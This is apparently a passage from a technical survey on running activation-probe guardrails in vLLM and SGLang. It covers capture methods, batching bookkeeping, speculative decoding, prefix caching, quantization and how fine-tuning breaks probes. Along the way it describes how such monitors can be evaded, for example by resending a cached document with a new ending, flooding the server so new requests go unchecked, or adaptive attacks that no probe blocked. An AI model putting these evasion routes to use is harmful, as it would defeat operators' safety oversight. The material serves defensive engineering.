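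The client receives the file's location in the finished response, so this route can't stop a reply. An operator could still use it to screen prompts by requesting a single token, scoring the activations in the file, and sending the prompt again for the full answer. That takes two requests per prompt, though prefix caching may avoid much of the second prefill.

### The vLLM Hook plug-in

IBM's vLLM Hook divides the work between a worker, which captures data during the forward pass, and an analyzer, which turns the data into a score afterwards. Version 0 captured the data with forward hooks. According to *vLLM Hook v1*, the current version sets aside fixed buffers for each layer and builds the capture into the CUDA graphs by default. Forward hooks are still available when CUDA graphs are off.

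Running the analyzer afterwards is early enough to check a prompt. One of the plug-in's examples applies a probe to the last prompt token to estimate whether an agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The standard workflow analyzes a reply only after generating it, so an operator who wants to stop replies midway has to add that control.

Published timings for vLLM Hook vary widely. *vLLM.hook*, a set of IBM slides (Ko and Chen, 2026), gives timings for detecting malicious instructions on Granite-3.1-8B. Generation took 1.060 seconds without a check, 1.072 with vLLM Hook, and 1.153 when a second call to the same model did the check. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0 of vLLM Hook made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at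 one request per second.

Much of the difference comes from the workloads. Ko and Chen's detector needs attention data from selected parts of the model, while Yu and colleagues extracted the hidden states of every layer and made the engine wait for each copy to reach the CPU. Their result also predates the graph-based capture in version 1, which its developers say adds only a small overhead during decode.

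### Recording the read inside the graph

ProbeX keeps CUDA graphs on by adding a custom operation to one layer before the engine captures its graphs. The capture records this operation with the rest of the layer, so every replay copies the layer's activations into a buffer at a fixed address in GPU memory, where the probe can score them. *ProbeX* reports that this adds about 0% to the time per token. A later version that copies and scores in one kernel was no faster at the batch sizes typical of decode, but was 4.7 times as fast on large batches.

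To get the residual stream in vLLM and SGLang, the developer also has to add the two tensors that a layer returns. With this sum, ProbeX's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 to those from Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for running models in research. The sample hook for Llama-3.1-8B keeps only the first tensor, so it would give the wrong input to a probe trained on the full residual stream.

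A custom operation can still slow the engine. vLLM compiles each layer to merge neighbouring operations into faster ones, but a custom operation can force the compiler to split the graph. *PreFT* (2026) adds small trained adapters to a model during prefill. Splitting the graph added more time than its custom operation saved, so *PreFT* wrote the adapter directly into the layer's code.

The slowdown also grows with the number of layers monitored. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SGLang with Qwen2.5-7B, using one H200 GPU with CUDA graphs enabled. Its meter monitors errors in attention memory such as the KV cache, not safety, and does much more work per call than a linear probe. Running the meter at full rate in all 28 layers cut throughput by 52.8%. For comparison, a 194% increase in time per token is a 66% drop in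 throughput. With several dozen kernels merged into one, the loss was 10.16% for all 28 layers and 0.94% for one layer, the latter within measurement noise.

Before that, Wei and colleagues had tried to save compute by running the meter on one call in 64. This removed the overhead, but it also stopped the measurements. The Python test that decides whether to sample runs only during capture, so each captured graph either always runs the meter or never does. Their acceptance check still passed because it counted samples from before the capture. A safety probe missing from the graph would also add no overhead, and it would never flag anything.

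They solved this with a counter in GPU memory that increases whenever the meter runs. In one test it rose by 43,176, which matched 1,536 decode steps and 6 prefills in each of 28 layers. An operator can run the same check on a guardrail. Shu and colleagues' advice to score every second token also needs care here. The engine can copy the activations at every step and let code outside the graph skip half of the scores.

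To stop a reply, the engine also has to wait for the score. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that does this in vLLM. (This is a different group from those behind JBShield and MTK.) LMSM captures activations inside the compiled model and holds back output until the required checks are complete. It then releases the text, substitutes a refusal or stops the reply.

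With vLLM's default optimisations on, every detector tested kept at least 96% of normal throughput, compared with 17% to 85% for the integration methods that other designs need. On Qwen3-4B, a set of probes reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, from 39.4% to 3.3%. False refusals on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%.

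### Copying activations out in the background

Some tasks, such as training a new probe on live traffic, require getting the activations themselves off the GPU. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib to do this while the model keeps generating.

1. The developer inserts a custom operation, called a HookPoint, wherever a value is of interest, and the engine records it in the CUDA graph.
2. On each pass, the HookPoint copies the value into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the system starts filling again from the beginning when it reaches the end.
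3. The GPU then adds a short entry, with the position and length of the data, to a second ring buffer that the CPU can read cheaply.
4. A CPU thread watches for new entries and copies the data to main memory in the background.
5. Other threads add the request's identifier and token positions and send the result to a database.

Yu and colleagues tested this offline in Hugging Face Transformers on an H100 GPU, using Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B at batch sizes including 64. Seven HookPoints per layer added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks. In online tests with vLLM, they extracted the hidden states of all layers while requests arrived at random, so the batch size varied. The overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. On Llama-3.1-8B, the time per token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

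A smaller experiment helps explain why hooks are so slow. With Qwen3-1.7B and a batch of 64, DMI-Lib added 5% to the time of a decode step. Replacing its ring buffers with Python callbacks raised that overhead to 64%, almost all of it from slower computation rather than data transfer. The researchers attribute the slower computation to losing CUDA graph replay.

DMI-Lib's developers also compared it with vLLM's built-in hidden state extraction in ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. They measured prefill throughput for Qwen3-4B on one A100 GPU, excluding the overhead of permanent storage.

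| Batch size | Throughput lost with vLLM's extraction | Throughput lost with DMI-Lib |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 34.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% |

DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token in this test. All the DMI-Lib figures come from its developers, and this comparison appeared in a web post without peer review. It covers only prefill, so it doesn't measure the overhead of monitoring a reply token by token. The software is still a research preview, according to the *DMI* repository, and doesn't yet support SGLang.

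Capturing activations can also limit batch size and change the model's output. On an 80 GB H100, a 2 GB ring buffer reduced Qwen3-14B's maximum batch size from 124 to 116. On Qwen3-0.6B, capturing the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, while capturing attention queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed it slightly. Most jailbreak probes read the residual stream, so this change in output shouldn't affect them.

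### Which routes can stop a reply

| Route | Where the activations go | Can it stop a reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward hook | To a Python function during the forward pass | Yes, if the probe runs inside the hook, as in the monitor by Shu and colleagues |
| vLLM's extraction | To a file | No, but it can screen a prompt before a second request |
| vLLM Hook | To fixed GPU buffers, then to an analyzer | It can screen a prompt, but standard analysis of a reply comes too late |
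| Recorded operation | To a fixed GPU buffer | Yes, if the engine waits for the score, as in LMSM |
| DMI-Lib | To main memory, in the background | Only after a delay, and with extra software |

A forward hook can also be just a recorder. *vLLM-Lens*, for example, returns the activations once generation has finished.

With DMI-Lib, the model keeps generating during the transfer. If transferring and scoring an activation takes 50 milliseconds and each token takes 7.3, the reply is about seven tokens longer by the time the score arrives. The server can hold back those tokens, but then every user has a short wait.

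### Exporting activations or exporting a score

Suppose a model has 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, with two bytes per number. Exporting every layer for one token takes

$$46\times4{,}096\times2=376{,}832\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 377 KB. If the GPU computes the probe's score and exports only that, it takes 4 bytes as a standard 32-bit number. For a server that writes 256 replies at once, at 50 tokens per second each, the data rates are as follows.

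| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 layers | 377 KB | 4.8 GB |
| One layer | 8 KB | 105 MB |
| One score | 4 bytes | 51 KB |

Prefill processes tokens faster than decoding, so it produces activations faster. At 24,000 tokens per second, roughly the prefill rate in ProjectDMX's test, all 46 layers would produce 9 GB of activations per second. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that storing activations from four layers for an 8,000-token prompt takes 268 MB, while storing one score per token would take about 32 KB.

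The connection between GPU and CPU limits how much data a server can export. When Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded this connection by capturing 325 values per pass during prefill, including full attention patterns, processing took roughly seven to eight times as long as without capture. In a similar overload test, skipping capture for some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

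Dropping activation data is acceptable in research but dangerous for a guardrail. One of DMI-Lib's built-in strategies drops data from the newest requests first, so an attacker could flood the server and then send a harmful request while new requests go unchecked. If the guardrail's data for a request is missing, the server should hold or refuse the reply.

A guardrail rarely needs to export whole activations. The all-layer probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested sums one product per layer, so the GPU can keep a running total and export only the final score. The engine already sends each new token's ID to the CPU and can send the score with it. The probe still needs an operation in every layer, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the overhead accumulates even when each operation is small.

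### Keeping each score with its request

Serving engines use continuous batching, adding new requests to the running batch as soon as others finish. The activations of all requests in the batch arrive in one table with a row per token. If one request has a 500-token prompt and two others are each generating a token, the table has 502 rows. The sample hook in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* saves only the last row, which is correct for a single prompt but would ignore two of these three requests.

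*vLLM-Lens* handles this by reading vLLM's record of where each request's rows begin and which request they belong to. A monitor that keeps a running score must also store it under the request's identifier. If it stores the score by position in the batch, a new request can inherit the score of the one it replaced, or a harmful reply can lose its high score when it moves to a new position.

Failing to store scores separately for each request and reset them when a new request starts can disable a guardrail. When Zhang and colleagues tested LMSM without these two steps, ordinary batching caused the server to release 878 HarmBench responses that the same policy blocked with the steps in place.

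Batch rows that hold no request can also cause errors. The engine captures graphs for particular batch sizes, so a batch of 13 may run in a graph for 16 and leave three rows unused. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, a meter read memory beyond the valid rows, and the experiment finished normally but produced plausible, wrong numbers.

LMSM therefore records, for every request, whether each required check was completed, never reached, or failed. A reply can end before the policy's first scheduled check, for example, so the operator has to decide in advance how to treat that case. If a check fails because its data is missing, the server doesn't release the reply.

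Even with correct bookkeeping, the same request can get a slightly different score in a different batch, because the GPU's rounding depends on what else it is processing. This matters only for scores very close to the threshold. vLLM has a mode that removes the effect but lowers throughput.

### Models spread over several GPUs

Large models usually run on several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer's weights, and the GPUs add up their partial results. Every GPU then holds the same residual stream, so *vLLM-Lens* captures it from only one. A linear probe can run on that GPU as if it held the whole model.

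DMI-Lib gives each GPU its own ring buffers, which also lets it capture values that differ between GPUs. On Qwen3-14B, it increased running time by 1.7% to 3.3%. Going from one GPU to four made generation 2.22 times as fast with DMI-Lib and 2.25 times as fast without it.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. A single-layer probe runs where its layer is, while an all-layer probe has to combine one partial sum from each group of layers, which takes only a few bytes per token. *vLLM-Lens* supports both kinds of parallelism. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using 371 test samples. The run took under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. This shows that probes can run on very large models, but the test was offline and didn't involve stopping replies.

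### Draft tokens that the user never sees

Speculative decoding changes what a probe reads. As *H-Spec* (2026) explains, the draft model proposes $k$ tokens, and the main model processes all of them in a single pass. It accepts each draft token in turn with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{P_T}{P_D}\right),$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the main model gives the token and $P_D$ is the draft model's. At the first rejection, the engine discards the remaining draft tokens and samples a replacement for the rejected one. If the main model accepts the whole draft, the engine samples one additional token.

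A probe inside the main model therefore produces scores for tokens the user will never see. Suppose the running score is the moving average from earlier, with $\alpha=0.5$, a current value of −4 and a threshold of 0. The probe gives four draft tokens logits of −4, −4, +6 and +5, and the main model rejects the third, so the engine discards the last two. The running score should stay at −4. If the monitor updates it before verification, the score rises to +1 and then +3, and the guardrail stops a harmless reply because of the discarded tokens.

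The monitor should wait until verification finishes and use only the scores of accepted tokens. This adds no extra forward pass, because the verification pass has already produced the activations for those tokens. The server can release them as soon as the monitor clears them. Only the replacement or additional token has to wait for the next pass, because the main model hasn't processed it yet.

*Speculative Probing* avoids discarded tokens by running its probe only after each verification. It adds one or more learned vectors to the end of the accepted text, runs them through the draft model's layer, and classifies the result. The layer's KV cache already contains the earlier text, so the probe doesn't have to process it again. The probe uses a temporary buffer and leaves the draft model's cache unchanged, so monitoring doesn't affect how many draft tokens the main model accepts. The developers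 estimate that each additional classifier adds less than 1% overhead.

Draft lengths can also vary between requests. *PolyGraph* (2026) points out that when a batch uses a rectangular table, every request gets as many rows as the longest draft has tokens. If one of 32 requests has a draft of eight tokens and the others have three each, the table has 256 rows, but only 101 contain draft tokens. A recorded probe has to work in graphs of several widths, and the monitor has to ignore the empty rows as well as the rejected tokens.

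vLLM's built-in extraction is awkward to combine with speculative decoding. The operator turns it on through the setting that normally selects a draft model, so a server that uses it for extraction presumably has to give up the speed gain from a real draft model.

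## Caching, quantization and model updates: keeping a probe valid

A probe is trained on activations from a particular model run in a particular way. Caching, quantization and model updates can make the activations it receives in deployment differ from those it was trained on, even if the probe itself hasn't changed. The server still runs and the probe still returns scores, so operators will notice a loss of accuracy only if they measure it.

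### What prefix caching hides from a probe

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the keys and values for that text and reuses them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the engine divides the KV cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens. It identifies each full block by the tokens in it and all the tokens before it, and reuses the block when a new request starts with the same tokens. This doesn't change the model's answers, but the engine doesn't run the reused tokens through the layers again, so a probe has no new activations to read for them.

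Suppose an operator's instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each user's request adds 100. With blocks of 16 tokens, the instructions fill exactly 125 blocks. Once those blocks are in the cache, the engine computes activations for only the last 100 tokens of each new prompt, so a probe designed to scan every token receives 100 of 2,100 positions, or less than 5%.

A probe on the last token still works with caching, because the engine always computes that token and attention still draws on the cached part of the prompt. In *ProbeX*, last-token activations with and without caching had a cosine similarity of 0.99997. Detectors that read a few more tokens can miss some of their input. If a user repeats a whole prompt, SGLang recomputes only its last token, so RTV, which needs activations from the last five, would be missing four.

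The missing tokens can also change the score of a harmless prompt. If the 2,000 shared tokens have an average score of −4 and the user's 100 tokens average −1, a probe that takes the mean returns −3.9 when the shared prefix is not cached and −1 when it is. With a threshold of −2, the guardrail would flag the same request only when the prefix is cached.

An attacker might be able to exploit this. Suppose they paste a long document with a harmful request near the start, and the guardrail refuses it at the end of prefill. The document's blocks usually stay in the cache until the engine needs the memory. If the attacker sends the document again with a new last sentence, a scanning probe reads only the new ending and may let the prompt through. vLLM lets operators add a salt to a request so that different customers can't share cached blocks, but this wouldn't stop an attacker from reusing their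 own.

On one workload with shared prefixes, *ProbeX* found that probes reading tokens before the last were missing 94.4% of positions. Forcing the engine to recompute the missing positions lowered throughput by a factor of about 2.2. Both numbers come from one repository and depend heavily on how much text the requests share. A user's report in the discussion of an SGLang code change, *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), independently supports the mechanism. The user reported that sending the same request several times returned the hidden state of only one prompt token.

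### Storing scores with the cached blocks

Recomputation loses most of the savings from caching. The alternative is to save the probe's results and reuse them along with the cached keys and values. This works because, as Schmitt-Ulms points out, an activation, like a key or a value, stays valid as long as the text before it is the same.

Two systems already do this for whole activations. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a store for pipelines in which a second model needs the first model's hidden states, for example to produce speech. The store files them under the same keys as the KV cache, drops them when the matching KV entries are gone, and returns them only up to the first gap. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a similar store in CPU memory, which uses the KV cache's block and slot numbers and joins the stored states to newly computed ones.

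A guardrail could store much less. One score per token takes 8 kilobytes for the 2,000 shared tokens, and some detectors don't need every score. A probe that takes the maximum over tokens needs only one number per head at the end of each block. An attention probe with ten heads can save its 20 running numbers at the end of each block, which takes 10 kilobytes for 125 blocks. When a new request reuses the prefix, the probe can continue from the saved values.

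Neither system stores safety scores, so this design is untested as a guardrail. It would need at least two precautions. If a block's keys and values are in the cache but its score is missing, the engine should treat the block as uncached and recompute it. The storage key should also include the probe's version, or scores from an old probe will remain in use after an update.

### Storing the model at lower precision

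Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. With 4 bits, a group of weights might share 15 levels, from −7 to 7 times a common step. If the largest weight in the group is 0.70, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3. But if the group also contains a weight of 7.0, the step has to be 1, and 0.31 becomes 0. Better methods limit the effect of rounding errors. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical activations.

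The probes in *ProbeX* still worked when the model used 8-bit floating-point weights (FP8), an 8-bit KV cache, or 4-bit weights from AWQ or GPTQ. Plain 4-bit rounding broke one of them, a layer-20 probe for private information, lowering its AUROC by 0.23.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, by Evan Duan, gives broader evidence on quantization. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them unchanged on quantized versions of those models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 16 of 840 tests (1.9%) and never fell below 0.70. The formats included GPTQ and AWQ, which Duan tested only on Qwen, but not plain 4-bit rounding. Duan's results agree with ProbeX's where the two overlap, but the evidence that plain rounding breaks a probe comes only from ProbeX.

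ProbeX also includes a check for this kind of damage. It takes the probe's weight vector $w$ and computes a fresh difference of means $d$ between the two classes on the quantized model. It then compares their alignment with the alignment on the original 16-bit model:

$$R=\frac{\cos(w,\,d_{\text{quantized}})}{\cos(w,\,d_{\text{16-bit}})} .$$

For example, if the cosine was 0.40 on the original model and is 0.39 after quantization, $R$ is 0.98 and the probe still points the right way. If the cosine has dropped to 0.02, $R$ is 0.05. Across the 53 combinations ProbeX tested, $R$ fell to about zero in every case where the probe broke and in no others.

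That result is limited evidence for the check, because the developer devised the check after seeing the same 53 combinations. Few of them can have been broken, since only one format did any damage. The "label-free" check needs no new labels, but it still requires knowing which class each calibration prompt belongs to, and an operator who has such prompts can measure the AUROC directly. $R$ also can't detect an offset that quantization adds equally to every activation. The difference of means stays the same, so $R$ is 1, but every score moves relative to the threshold.

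### Why a changed model can break an old probe

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It optimizes the model's output without constraining its intermediate vectors to stay the same, so they can shift away from the ones an old probe was trained on.

Two models can even give identical answers with different activations. Suppose the second model's final activations are $h'=Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and that the weights $U$ which turn activations into next-word scores change to $U'=UA^{-1}$. Then

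$$U'h'=UA^{-1}Ah=Uh ,$$

so the output is the same. An old probe, however, now computes $w^\top Ah$ instead of $w^\top h$. If $A$ turns a two-number vector by 90 degrees, a harmful activation of (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and the score from a probe with weights (1, 0) drops from 2 to 0. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that under standard conditions this is the only way in which the final layers of two such models can differ, apart from a constant shift. Their proof doesn't cover the middle layers, where most probes read.

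A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so its activations usually stay related to the old ones. A model trained from scratch doesn't start from those weights, and its activation vectors may even have a different number of dimensions.

### How old probes perform on updated models

Duan's study also measured the effect of fine-tuning. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. These matrices can stay separate or be merged into the model, and QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model. The updates taught general instruction following, safer behaviour or the removal of private information. Each test in the table combines one model, one monitoring task, one update, one of six layers and one of five versions of the probe.

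| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Almost exactly the same probes failed whether the LoRA adapter was kept separate or merged into the model, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the server loads them. The 2,520 tests are not fully independent, because they share two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs.

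Probes for some monitoring tasks degraded much more often than others. Across all updates, including quantization, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for a task based on XSTest. Quantization did little harm, so the figure for harmful prompts implies that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about half of the tests after fine-tuning.

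AUROC also understates the loss for a guardrail with a strict threshold. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The second figure is noisy because, with at most about 150 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate means one or two false positives. In a smaller comparison, probes on the model's responses lost 0.08 of AUROC while probes on prompts lost 0.03, so guardrails that monitor replies as the model writes them may lose more accuracy.

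Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports a more encouraging result. He trained probes on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a reasoning version that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from its larger model R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from OR-Bench.

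A rotation can leave a linear probe's scores unchanged because the probe responds only to movement along its weight vector. If the direction separating the classes turned 30 degrees away from that vector and nothing else mattered, the probe would keep about 87% of the separation. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

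The two studies conflict less than they appear to. XSTest was also the most stable task in Duan's study. Tsatsos picked a good layer for each model, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and found that failures occurred mostly in particular combinations of task and layer. A developer who detects a broad distinction at a well-chosen layer may therefore get results closer to Tsatsos's, but can't know this without testing.

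Even in Tsatsos's study, the default threshold was no longer suitable for the reasoning models. With it, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, although the ranking of prompts had hardly changed.

### Moving a probe to the new model

When a probe fails after fine-tuning, the model usually still represents the distinction the probe was trained to detect. In 42 tests, Duan trained new probes on the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that, unlike training a new probe, needs no labelled examples.

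The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $M$ that converts new activations into old ones, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert Mh'_i-h_i\rVert^2 .$$

The old probe then takes $Mh'$ as input. For a linear probe, this adds no computation at run time. Since $w^\top Mh' = (M^\top w)^\top h'$, the operator can compute the new weights $M^\top w$ once and store them. The operator can combine $M$ with the first-layer weights of an MLP probe in the same way.

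This repair succeeded in all 111 tests that needed it. The criterion was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is far too low for a guardrail. Typical results were much better, with probes for harmful prompts returning to about 0.955, compared with 0.951 before the update. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so the improvement depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

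Transferring a probe to a different model is harder, and jailbreak probes seem to transfer worst. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, including one for jailbreaks. Like Duan, they matched the models on unlabelled prompts, but only along the directions the probes use. The table gives AUROC for three of the probes, transferred without any labels from the new model.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-7B (original) | Qwen 3B | Qwen 14B | Qwen Coder 7B | Mistral-7B |
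|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 |

One possible reason is that jailbreak detection depends partly on how safety training has taught a model to respond to attacks, which differs between developers, while most models represent sentiment in similar ways. A jailbreak probe with an AUROC of 0.669 is too inaccurate to use as a guardrail, and a team that tested the transfer only on toxicity would have missed the problem.

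Lee and Kondor match only the directions their probes use, so that the operator can tell in advance from the weights if a new probe relies on other directions. Such a probe should transfer less well. With this method, a privacy probe outside the set reached only about 0.68 on Mistral. Matching the full activations gave 0.93, but the operator would have had no sign beforehand that the result could be trusted.

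Other work on transfer concerns different tasks. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small Pythia models and found that most worked reasonably well, though those for code and for identifying languages needed retraining. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps one model's activations into another's to reuse a hallucination probe.

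### Checks before and after a change

These results support the following routine for an operator who runs a probe as a guardrail.

1. **Save a reference.** Before the change, keep a fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts with their labels, the old model's activations at the probe's layers, and the probe's scores. The repair needs activations from both models, and the old one may no longer be running when the problem appears.
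2. **Test with the cache empty and full.** Send each test prompt twice and compare the number of tokens scored and the final score. Then repeat the prompt with a different ending.
3. **Match the effort to the change.** Quantization with an established method calls for a spot check. Any fine-tuning calls for a full test, however small the update. If there are too many probes to test at once, start with the narrowest tasks, since the privacy probes failed most often.
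4. **Measure detection at the working false positive rate.** A stable AUROC is not enough, and neither is an angle between old and new directions. An alignment near zero is a sign that the probe has broken, but Tsatsos's probes worked after a turn of 35 degrees.
5. **Set the threshold again.** Use harmless traffic processed by the new model, with the same caching and the same rule for combining scores as in production.
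6. **Repair, then retrain.** If detection has dropped, fit the matrix on unlabelled prompts and test the result on the labelled set. If that isn't enough, train a new probe.

Until the probe has passed, a cascade needs extra care, because an attack that the old probe clears never reaches the guard model. During this period, the operator can lower the escalation threshold or send everything to the guard model, which takes more compute.

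## Detection on unfamiliar traffic and under attack

A probe that receives the right activations can still fail when the prompts change. Developers usually report a probe's score on a held-out split, a part of the dataset that they set aside before training. The held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so a high score only shows that the probe works on similar prompts. Live traffic contains other topics and styles, and some users search for prompts that the probe will miss.

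### How a probe learns a shortcut

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in its training data. Suppose all the harmful training prompts concern biology and all the harmless ones concern everyday matters. A probe might then learn the score

$$z = 3\times\text{biology} + 1\times\text{harmful intent} - 2 ,$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With the threshold at 0, it classifies four prompts as follows.

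| Prompt | Biology | Harmful intent | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a pathogen | 1 | 1 | +2 | Flagged |
| Question about a recipe | 0 | 0 | −2 | Passed |
| Homework on cell division | 1 | 0 | +1 | Wrongly flagged |
| Request for malware | 0 | 1 | −1 | Missed |

A held-out split from this dataset contains only prompts like the first two, so the probe gets a perfect score on it. The probe makes mistakes only on prompts whose topic does not match their intent.

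### Comparing two harmless collections

A developer can look for shortcuts by measuring the probe's AUROC at telling apart two collections of harmless requests. A probe that responded only to harm would score about 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran this test on two linear probes for Vicuna-7B. One probe reads an early layer and the other a middle layer, and both were trained on the same data. The harmful prompts were 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart.

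| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against matched harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Undisguised harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| Prompts from an adaptive attack blocked | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions flagged | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Matched harmless prompts flagged | 26% | 7% |
| Alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | 15% | 1% |

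The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector. A developer who tested it only on harmful and harmless prompts from different sources could easily mistake it for a good harm detector.

The middle-layer probe detects harm in undisguised requests, but its 0.792 on the harmless collections means that its score also depends on where a prompt comes from. This isn't always a fault, since a good detector might give somewhat higher scores to a collection with more questions about weapons or crime. Still, the dependence makes it hard to find one threshold that suits every kind of traffic.

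### Thresholds that don't transfer

Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of prompts in a check on the same collection, and 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts (95% confidence interval 18% to 35%).

A moderate shift in scores can cause such a jump. If harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1.8% of those prompts is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If another group of harmless prompts has the same spread but scores 1.45 standard deviations higher on average, about 26% of them exceed the threshold. The probe can still rank most harmful prompts above these harmless ones, which is why its AUROC on the benchmark remained high.

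The benchmark's harmless prompts are unusually difficult because they deliberately resemble the harmful ones. A real service would receive a mixture. If 10% of its harmless traffic resembled the benchmark and the rest resembled the general instructions, the probe would flag

$$0.9\times1.8\% + 0.1\times26\% \approx 4.2\%$$

of it, more than twice the rate the developer measured. Most of the false flags would fall on that 10%, which might be security researchers or chemists with legitimate questions. An average over all traffic would hide how often the guardrail interrupts them, so the developer should measure their false positive rate separately.

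### Training a probe to need more than one clue

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* examines how probes that monitor replies during generation can rely on a few high-scoring tokens, such as the name of a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and raise false alarms when specialists use the same terms. The researchers note that these false alarms persisted even though Anthropic's training data included many harmless conversations about these subjects, so they attribute part of the problem to how training combines token scores.

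Their remedy has two parts. One is the pooling rule from the section on token scores, which here averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text. The other is a penalty on uneven scores within harmless exchanges. If $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit at token $t$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the logits with weights $p_t$. These weights give more influence to positions the probe rates as harmful. Suppose an exchange has ten positions. If all of them score −4, the penalty is 0. If one scores +4 and the other nine score −4, the penalty is about 16, which the training procedure multiplies by 0.01 before adding it to the loss.

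The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, where dangerous passages may be far apart. Applying it to every exchange made detection worse.

To compare designs, they used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The score is in effect an average detection rate over that range, and random guessing would score about 2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, their version of Google DeepMind's rolling attention probe scored 93.4% on attacks by human testers mixed with ordinary harmless chats, but only 19.6% on a collection of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. The new design scored 96.0% and 68.3% on the same two tests. The harmful examples also differed between the tests, so the harmless biology conversations may not account for the whole drop. Even so, the test against everyday chat clearly overstated how well both probes work.

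The researchers report that their method improved the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. The improvement was smaller on chemistry, where they measured the effects of the two changes separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 78.9% with Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss to 81.0% with the eight-window average, and to 81.7% with the variance penalty added. This gain is uncertain because results varied by 1 to 3 percentage points between training runs. The improvement on Qwen3-8B, from 73.5% to 76.2%, was larger than the variation.

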